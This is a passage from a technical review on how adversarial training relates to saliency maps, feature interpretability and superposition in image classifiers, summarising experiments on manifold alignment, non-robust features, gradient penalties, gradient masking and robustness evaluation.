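Suppose the first of two features is about 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always within 0.01 of zero. The score x₁ + 10x₂ classifies these data perfectly, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size. But its gradient, (1, 10), points almost entirely in a direction in which the data hardly vary, and a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.1 can overturn the decision at (1, 0). The score x₁ is just as accurate, but its gradient is (1, 0), and overturning the same decision takes a change of length 1. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial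 Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, proposed that adversarial training removes this kind of tilt from the decision boundary. On three image datasets, they found that adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the data manifold than those for ordinary networks.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how adversarial training affects the gradient. They used generated digits whose manifold they knew exactly, and calculated the length of the gradient's component along the manifold as a fraction of its total length. This fraction was 0.31 for an ordinary network, 0.68 for one trained against ℓ2 attacks and about 0.1 for a random direction. In ordinary training, it rose quickly at first and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training prevented the fall.

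High accuracy does not ensure that gradients lie along the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients perpendicular to the manifold on almost half the data. They also warn that a random direction along the manifold would look structured too, even though it contains no information about the network.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* connects this geometry to robustness. For a very small random change u, a network's output changes by about ⟨∇f, u⟩. If u_off is the part of u that leads away from the manifold and ∇f_off is the matching part of the gradient, averaging over Gaussian noise gives

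$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

For the gradient (1, 10) this ratio is 100/101, and for (1, 0) it is 0. So if a network mostly ignores unrealistic changes, its gradient consists mostly of realistic ones. The formula does not explain why training should produce such a network, since ordinary attacks and gradient penalties treat all directions alike.

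The paper's answer is that the rest of the loss does not. A gradient penalty splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla f_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but training can reduce its sensitivity in other directions without causing more errors on realistic images. Training should therefore reduce the off-manifold sensitivity first. If the penalty is too strong, it also reduces the sensitivity that the network needs along the manifold.

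On CIFAR-10, networks with little or no robustness training reacted more strongly to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold of realistic images. Stronger robustness training at first reduced only the off-manifold reaction. Beyond a certain strength, it also reduced the reaction along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply. This pattern held for the gradient penalty, adversarial training and a method that adds random noise. It explains why gradients match realistic changes best at an intermediate level of robustness.

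A map could stay on the manifold and still highlight a realistic but irrelevant background. The paper therefore divides images into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. It proves that the gradients of the best possible classifier involve only the signal. On handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added, an ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and a robust network was much less sensitive to it.

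However, the division depends on the data. A shortcut such as the lawn behind a dog counts as signal, so even a perfect classifier's map could highlight it. The paper also has no rigorous proof that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity first, and its measurements rely on another network's estimates of the manifold.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) offers the same idea as a reason why the gradients of robust face-recognition models trace eyes, noses and mouths, which makes it easier to reconstruct faces from these models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that the set of inputs a network assigns to a concept has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. This fits the general idea but does not test the claim about gradients.

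### Which explanation accounts for what

| Observation | Distance to the boundary | Norm of the attack | Data manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps look more like the image on average | Yes | No | Yes |
| ℓ∞ training makes maps sparser, ℓ2 training does not | No | Yes | No |
| Small budgets improve maps at little cost in accuracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Too much robustness makes maps worse | No | No | Yes |
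| Maps leave out irrelevant objects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output-side stability gets worse | No | No | No |

The manifold explanation covers the most observations but is the hardest to test, because nobody knows the manifold of real photographs. The norm explanation makes the most specific prediction, and the comparison of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training supports it. Together, they can explain why Margeloiu and colleagues saw sharper maps after ℓ2 training, since such training can remove unrealistic directions from the gradient without concentrating it on fewer pixels.

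## Robustness and the features inside a network

A robust network could have clear saliency maps and still contain hidden units that nobody can interpret, because the maps show which pixels affect the output, not which patterns the units have learned to detect. Adversarial training might make the units easier to interpret by removing patterns people can't perceive, or by reducing how many features share the same neurons.

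### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

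$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \;\;\text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \;\;\text{(robustly useful)}$$

In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset, the strong feature is robustly useful, while the weak ones are useful but non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that real images contain many non-robust features and that adversarial examples work by changing them. They tested this as follows:

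1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a new class for each training image and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, such as cats labelled "deer". The new class was random in one version and depended on the old class in the other, where every cat, for example, became a "deer".

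| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to judge than the ImageNet ones because the nine ImageNet classes are very uneven, with dogs covering 118 of the 203 original categories.

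The version with fixed classes is the stronger evidence, although its accuracy is lower. A network that had learned from visible shapes would call every unperturbed cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on this version classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned features from the tiny perturbations that also hold for ordinary photographs. In the version with random classes, some of the accuracy could have come from robust features, which the perturbations may also have changed slightly. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh that found a small effect of this kind.

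Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but teach a second network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

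Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images without any attacks, and repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

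| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2, ε = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, images matched to a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |

Changing only the data produced over half the robustness that adversarial training does, which suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from patterns in the images rather than from the training method.

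### Faithful explanations of an ordinary network

If an ordinary network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, a faithful explanation has to include those patterns and will look meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both meaningful and faithful. Like Ross and Doshi-Velez, they object that tidying up explanations hides part of what the network uses.

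This is a strong argument for changing the training instead of the explanation method. However, the experiments show only that a classifier can be fairly accurate using imperceptible patterns. They don't measure how much an ordinary network's decision on a given photograph depends on those patterns. The definition of a robust feature is also based only on an attacker's budget, not on human judgement, so it includes shortcuts such as a coloured patch next to a mole.

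### Reconstructing images from a representation

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked directly at what robust networks store. They call the activations of the last hidden layer the representation R(x). Starting from an image x₁, they searched for a change δ that gives it the representation of a different image x₂:

$$\min_{\delta} \left\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\right\|_2$$

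With an ordinary network, a barely visible change to x₁ was enough to make its representation almost the same as that of x₂. With a robust network, the search produced an image that resembled x₂, even when it started from random noise or when x₂ belonged to a class missing from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of the change, the robust network's representation stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than the budget used in training. The effect therefore extends well beyond the small perturbations that adversarial training directly controls.

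They also visualised individual units by changing an image to maximise the unit's activation. For ordinary networks, this usually gives patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers improve the pictures by adding constraints, such as favouring images that stay similar under small shifts and rotations, but then nobody knows how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints. For robust networks, the method produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, without these constraints. A given unit produced the same pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

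The robust ResNet-50 was 92.4 per cent accurate on the nine-class version of ImageNet, compared with 98.0 per cent for the ordinary one. On all 1,000 classes, the figures were 57.9 and 76.1 per cent. The evidence for interpretability is mostly pictures that the researchers judged by eye. A good reconstruction shows only that the representation contains information about an image, and some of that information may not affect the predicted class.

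### Whether people understand the units better

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understood single units in nine image networks, including an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The example images were either real photographs or synthetic ones made by maximising or minimising the unit's activation. For each network, at least 63 people judged 84 randomly chosen units.

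With synthetic images, participants did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and better than on every other network except GoogLeNet, one of the oldest. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim about visualisations. But real photographs helped far more than synthetic images for every network, including the robust one. With photographs, participants answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that none of the factors they varied, including the training method, made units more interpretable.

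Adversarial training thus seems to improve one way of displaying a unit more than the unit itself. Nourelahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their localisation tests, where only gradient-based maps improved. Choosing the photographs that most activate a unit doesn't use a gradient, so there is no gradient noise for adversarial training to remove.

The test included only one robust network, and its units came from many layers, whereas Engstrom and colleagues visualised only the last hidden layer. The 80 per cent score also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the most extreme in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two non-robust networks with slightly less extreme photographs, scores fell sharply, and with synthetic images they were close to chance.

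### Three features in two dimensions

The other possible link between robustness and readable units is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features: fur, wheels and leaves. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

An image with feature values x₁, x₂ and x₃ has the activations h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. A unit in the next layer measures fur by projecting h onto w₁:

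$$w_1 \cdot h = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3$$

and switches on if the result exceeds 0.5. The last two terms are interference from wheels and leaves. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the interference does no harm. Fur alone gives its full value, while wheels or leaves alone give a negative result, which keeps the unit off. An attacker, however, can combine features in ways that ordinary images do not. In this table, the attacker may change each feature by 0.15:

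| | Fur | Wheels | Leaves | Fur measured, three dimensions | Fur measured, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Attacked image | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The attacked image still has enough fur to pass the threshold, and a layer with a separate dimension for each feature would measure it correctly. In two dimensions, the measurement falls below 0.5 and the unit switches off. Half of the drop comes from the unrelated features, wheels and leaves. In a large layer, much smaller overlaps can still add up. If 1,000 features each overlap with fur by 0.05, changing each of them by 0.01 shifts the measurement by 0.5.

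A network's vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition. If the next layer only had to pick the largest of the three features, this arrangement would be safe. Each measurement equals 1.5 times the feature's value minus half the total of all three values, and because that total is the same for every feature, the largest feature always has the largest measurement.

### Vulnerability and superposition in toy models

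In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When each feature is rarely active, these networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The researchers attacked the networks with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features stored per dimension. They reasoned that if superposition were a main cause of adversarial examples, robust networks would store fewer features, making them less accurate and perhaps more interpretable. However, they were hesitant to apply this to real networks.

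*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both, and roughly halved the average interference between features. As in the example with three features, the arrangement of features mattered as well as their number. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, and robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict.

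Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, because nobody has a complete list of its features. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks with different levels of robustness. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks, which are less accurate, have less varied activations, and these would be easier to reconstruct however the network arranged its features.

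In the last group of layers, images altered by a many-step attack activated 351 autoencoder features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. This is consistent with the attack working through many overlapping features. But a single-step attack raised the average only to 128, so not all attacks cause a large increase.

### Replies and further tests

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. He used the same kind of toy network but made 30 features strong, by multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak, by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level he tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100.

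Elimadi's set-up made this result very likely. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average length of the inputs, and that length depends almost entirely on the strong features. The attacker could therefore change a weak feature by several times its largest possible value, so storing that feature could hardly have helped the network. Elimadi hasn't tested real networks, and he leaves open whether less superposition would make them easier to interpret. If he is right, robust networks would be easier to describe partly because they contain fewer features.

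Another measurement conflicts with this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that Bereska and colleagues estimated the effective number of features in trained networks from how evenly activity spreads over a sparse autoencoder's features. Adversarial training lowered this number when the task was complex or the network small, but raised it when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. The survey concludes that overlapping features can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody has established how common this is in deep networks or whether vulnerability requires overlap.

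Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined the attacks themselves. Their small linear networks squeeze evidence for several classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. If W is the matrix that maps the input to this layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions for two classes, the most efficient ℓ2 attack from class b to class a is

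$$\delta \;\propto\; W^{\top}(w_a - w_b)$$

The attacks found by search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 would be a perfect match. This match provides little evidence about superposition, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form. A more informative test gave the layer as many dimensions as classes. The class directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks could change the prediction without also changing the correct answer.

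Superposition may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They compared these side effects with the overlaps between class directions in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. But according to the survey, the networks' resistance to attack stayed low at every width. Interference in the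 final layer therefore helps to predict what an attack does, but removing most of it didn't make these networks robust. Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay had a similar effect, reducing the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* recommends weight decay to stabilise saliency maps, so a method that stabilises explanations of the input may also make features overlap more inside the network.

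### Attacks and natural corruption

Robustness to attack doesn't always come with robustness to ordinary damage such as noise or blur. Leavitt and Morcos compared the two using their selectivity penalty, which changes how strongly units favour a single class. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) reports that lowering selectivity made networks better at classifying corrupted images but more vulnerable to single-step and many-step attacks. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 with lower selectivity was more robust to 14 of 15 types of corruption.

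Their explanation for the benefit is that spreading information about a class over many units dilutes the effect of a corruption on any one of them. Highly selective units are also easy to label, so whether this form of readability helps depends on the kind of robustness a designer needs. A designer has a reason to prefer low selectivity if the concern is blurred or noisy photographs, and to avoid it if the concern is deliberate attacks.

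## Whether training for better explanations makes a network robust

Adversarial training gives a network clearer saliency maps as a side effect. If the reverse were also true, a designer could make a network robust by training it for clear maps, without attacking every training image. This is hard to test because a penalty meant to improve the direction of the input gradient may also shorten it, and a shorter gradient can make a network more robust whatever its direction. Another problem is that most attacks follow the gradient, so training that interferes with the gradient can make a network look more robust than it is.

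### Training towards a robust network's maps

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *Does Interpretability of Neural Networks Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a network to reproduce the saliency maps of a robust one. For each training image x, they computed the robust network's SmoothGrad map, set its weaker values to zero and used the result as a target I(x). The new network never trained on attacked images. It minimised

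$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\big\|I(x) - \nabla_x\, p_c(x)\big\|_2$$

where p_c is the probability of the correct class. The table shows their results on handwritten digits under a projected gradient descent attack. Accuracy on unaltered digits was about 99 per cent in every case.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Gradient length, correct class | Gradient length, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
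| Ordinary | 61.1% | 7.43 | 3.93 |
| Gradient penalty on all classes | 82.9% | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.2% | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| The same maps with pixels shuffled | 80.8% | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 61.0% | 5.45 | 2.37 |
| Adversarial | 90.2% | 2.48 | 1.47 |

Training towards shuffled maps, which show nothing recognisable, produced 20 of the 24 points gained with the real ones. Noack and colleagues attribute these 20 points to smaller gradients, since a robust network's maps have small values and shuffling preserves them. They attribute the remaining 4 points to the selective use of features, meaning that the real maps guide the network towards features an attacker can't easily change.

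The evidence here for the second conclusion is weak. Noack and colleagues describe the gradients in the real and shuffled cases as similar in size, but with shuffled maps the correct class's gradient was half as long and the other classes' gradients were 40 per cent longer. An attacker can raise a wrong class's score as well as lower the right one's, so the longer gradients could explain the 4-point difference. On CIFAR-10, training towards the maps did about as well as the gradient penalty (51.4 against 51.3 per cent).

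The alignment measure that Etmann and colleagues use shows why the gradient's direction and size are hard to separate. For a linear classifier without a constant, alignment equals the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient, so better alignment at the same score requires a shorter gradient. For the image (3, 4), the weights (0, 1.25) and (0.6, 0.8) both give a score of 5, but the first have a length of 1.25 and an alignment of 4, while the second have a length of 1 and an alignment of 5. Any robustness that follows could come from the change in direction or the change in length.

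### Separating direction from size

The later journal version, *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, gives each cause its own term:

$$L(\theta, x, y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla_x S_c,\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \big\|\nabla_x S_c\big\|_2$$

Here S_c is the correct class's score. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The target keeps its signs, which the preprint discarded, so it distinguishes pixels that should be brighter from those that should be darker. The table gives accuracy in per cent under ℓ∞ attacks.

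| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Gradient penalty on all classes | 60.6 | 32.3 |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 56.0 | 28.0 |
| Maps from a robust network, shuffled | 54.4 | 29.2 |
| Maps from a robust network | 66.9 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial (the network that supplied the maps) | 73.0 | 59.4 |

Shuffled maps again produced most of the gain, 45 of 58 points on MNIST and 28 of 46 on CIFAR-10. But the part that depended on the maps' content was now larger, and on CIFAR-10 it was 17 points at equal accuracy on unaltered images. Noack and colleagues also shuffled varying proportions of the pixels on MNIST, from 10 per cent to all of them. The more pixels they shuffled, the less robust the network became, even though the correct class's gradient also became shorter. If short gradients were the only cause, robustness should have increased.

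The maps' content therefore matters, but this may be because the maps come from a robust network. Maps from an ordinary network, even after cleaning with SmoothGrad, worked about as well as shuffled ones. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) treats input gradients as a way to transfer robustness from one network to another, and the same may be happening here.

Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy the robust network. SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than that network's plain gradients, and on MNIST at ε = 0.25 the new network was right 41 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the network that supplied the maps. However, a SmoothGrad map averages gradients from many points around an image, so it contains more information about how the robust network behaves near that image. This extra information could help the new network whether or not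 people find the map clearer.

In the preprint, Noack and colleagues claimed evidence that robustness and interpretability have a "bidirectional" relationship. In the journal version, they call the reverse direction, from interpretability to robustness, unclear and say that their method isn't a practical defence because it first needs an adversarially trained network. They still conclude that interpretable gradients are "a crucial factor" in robustness, but their results with maps from ordinary networks don't support a claim that strong.

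### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose the loan classifier rounds its score to the nearest 0.05. The rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method changes nothing. The classifier seems robust, but the earlier attack, which changes each feature by 0.1, still overturns the approval. An attacker could find this change by using the gradient of a similar classifier that doesn't round its score, or by trying changes and watching the decision.

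Penalties on the gradient carry a particular risk of masking because they act on the gradient at the training images, and a network might satisfy them there while remaining easy to fool nearby. Researchers therefore need attacks that don't all depend on the gradient in the same way. The usual standard is AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. It combines four attacks:

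- two versions of projected gradient descent that follow different losses and need no manual tuning
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error and seems to work even on some networks with masked gradients
- Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients at all.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

Noack and colleagues attacked their networks only with projected gradient descent. In the journal version, they ran it for 40 steps from each of three random starting points and averaged the results. A stricter test would count an attack on an image as successful if any of the three runs fooled the network. Their ℓ2 attack on MNIST also seems weak, since an ordinary network still classified 78 per cent of the attacked images correctly. The true robustness of their networks could therefore be lower than reported.

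### Aligned gradients without a robust network

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided both robust networks and attacked images during training. Their loss compares the gradient of every class's score with a target g(x, k) for that class:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{k}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x S_k(x),\, g(x, k)\big)\Big]$$

The simplest targets point from the image towards an example of class k, or towards the average of that class's training images. The best targets come from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. It estimates which small change would make a noisy image more typical of the whole dataset, or of a single class. Subtracting the dataset estimate from the estimate for class k leaves the change that makes the image look more like class k in particular.

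Ganz and colleagues did run AutoAttack. These are their results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Targets from class averages | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Targets from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

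Aligned gradients clearly made these networks more robust, and masking is unlikely to explain the gain. Adversarial training still did better against the type of attack it had trained on, by 5 points for ℓ2 and 14 for ℓ∞, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images by less. Training with the diffusion targets did better than ℓ2 adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks.

In two other settings, training with the diffusion targets worked much better than adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with these targets classified 61 per cent of images correctly under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 43 per cent after adversarial training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the figures were 66 and 46 per cent. Under the ℓ∞ attack, adversarial training kept a small lead for the transformer, by 25 to 22 per cent. Adversarial training is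 known to work poorly when data is scarce, and the diffusion model provided extra guidance that the adversarially trained networks didn't have. With this guidance, the transformer was also more accurate on unaltered images than one trained in the ordinary way, by 86 to 81 per cent, so some of its advantage may come from better learning in general.

Adding the alignment loss to adversarial training brought small further gains. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack rose from 43.5 to 45.8 per cent.

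It is less clear that the gains come from gradients that make sense to people. Class averages are blurry, yet they produced most of the ℓ2 robustness that the diffusion targets did. A classifier that scores each class by

$$S_k(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_k\|_2^2$$

where r_k is the class average, has the gradient r_k − x and so matches these targets perfectly. It is also very smooth, and its decision boundaries lie halfway between the averages. The targets may therefore encourage robustness through the simple shape of the function they describe.

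Ganz and colleagues did not test shuffled targets or report gradient lengths. Their loss ignores gradient length, so training could still shrink the gradient. Reporting length alone wouldn't be enough, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the gradients ten times longer without changing any decision. The useful measurement would be the gradient's length relative to the gap between the scores, which determines how far an attacker has to move the input to change the decision.

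### Small gradients and gradients on edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the size and direction of the gradient separately, using a Swin transformer on the full ImageNet dataset. They trained one network on unaltered images only, using double backpropagation to penalise the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. They trained another with a penalty that pulled the direction of the class gradient towards a map of the image's edges, without constraining the gradient's size. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the saliency map and the edges, both on a logarithmic scale.

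| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Small gradients | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.56 |
| Gradients on edges | 76.8% | 35.0% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.56 |

Training for small gradients alone gave 92 per cent of the robustness of adversarial training and took 63 per cent of the time per batch. It also moved the saliency maps onto the edges, although the loss had no term for this. Small gradients can therefore produce both robustness and clearer maps, without either causing the other.

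This result is much better than Ross and Doshi-Velez's against white-box attacks, and the activation function seems to be a large part of the reason. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, the same penalty gave only 6.8 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and ruined accuracy on unaltered images. With GELU, a smooth alternative, it gave 30.0 per cent, close to the 32.6 per cent from adversarial training. A ReLU network's gradient has jumps, which make a penalty on the gradient hard to minimise.

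Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked the gradient-penalised network for gradient masking. Doubling the number of attack steps hardly helped the attacker, and accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. Attacks built on the penalised network itself reduced its accuracy to 54 per cent, while attacks transferred from the adversarially trained network reduced it only to 64 per cent. If the gradient had been masked, the transferred attacks would probably have done more damage. The penalised network is still less robust than the adversarially trained one. The difference appears a short distance from the image, where the penalised network's gradient grows faster.

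The edge experiment is their evidence that image-like gradients themselves cause robustness. The rise from 0 to 35 per cent under AutoAttack is a real effect, but the edge network was far less robust than the other two defended networks, even though it matched the edges best. They did not report how long its gradients were, so gradient shrinkage could again explain part of the gain. An edge map also covers every object in a picture, relevant or not, so matching it is a poor test of whether an explanation is right.

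In one failed attempt, they trained a network to match the picture's edges with its saliency map as usually displayed, which shows the size of each pixel's gradient but not its sign. Training produced such maps, but the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. A network can therefore have saliency maps that follow the picture and still be easy to fool.

### Two methods from 2026

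Two recent methods combine explanation penalties with adversarial training, so it is important to know which part produces the robustness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, train a ResNet-50 to give similar predictions and Grad-CAM maps before and after an attack. A separate loss pulls each Grad-CAM map towards a greyscale copy of the image. They chose this target because it needs no human annotation, but it marks a bright background as more important than a dark animal.

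The ablation study removed one part of the method at a time and covered eight photograph datasets. Average accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks was 13.1 per cent for ordinary training, 56.5 per cent for the full method and 58.1 per cent without the loss that guides the explanations. That loss therefore added no robustness on average. Its effect on the explanations was mixed, since with it, removing the highlighted region lowered the prediction more on four datasets and less on the other four. The reduced version still kept the Grad-CAM maps stable under attack, so the comparison doesn't show what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

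Chen and colleagues tested robustness against the fast gradient sign method, two stronger attacks that repeat it in small steps, and an attack based on a diffusion model. They did not run AutoAttack, so the absolute figures may be too high.

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME to find pixels that a network should not rely on. They flag a pixel if LIME rates it as important but a reference network doesn't, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its importance changes a lot between slightly altered copies of the image. They then train the network with the flagged pixels hidden, a penalty on the gradient at those pixels, and added examples made with the fast gradient sign method, and repeat the cycle. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack at ε = 0.01 rose from 44 to 71 per cent.

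The paper doesn't compare its method with adversarial training alone, so the gain could come entirely from training on the attacked examples. Its theoretical guarantee is also doubtful, because the calculation leaves out the flagged pixels once their gradients are small, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an attacker can add up many small effects.

Wang and colleagues tested only the single-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and one of their results looks like masking. On foggy images, accuracy under the single-step attack stayed at about 57 per cent across all three budgets, even when the budget tripled, but projected gradient descent at the largest budget, ε = 0.03, reduced it to 2 per cent. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network they trained only on single-step attacks. At one point, its accuracy was 52 per cent under the single-step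 attack and 10 per cent under a 100-step one.

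## Studies with people

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from automated measures. A few teams that changed a network's training also tested the result on people, but they measured very different things, from how convincing a picture looks to how quickly someone completes a task.

A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's output. Effects on trust and on how well people worked with a model were also mixed.

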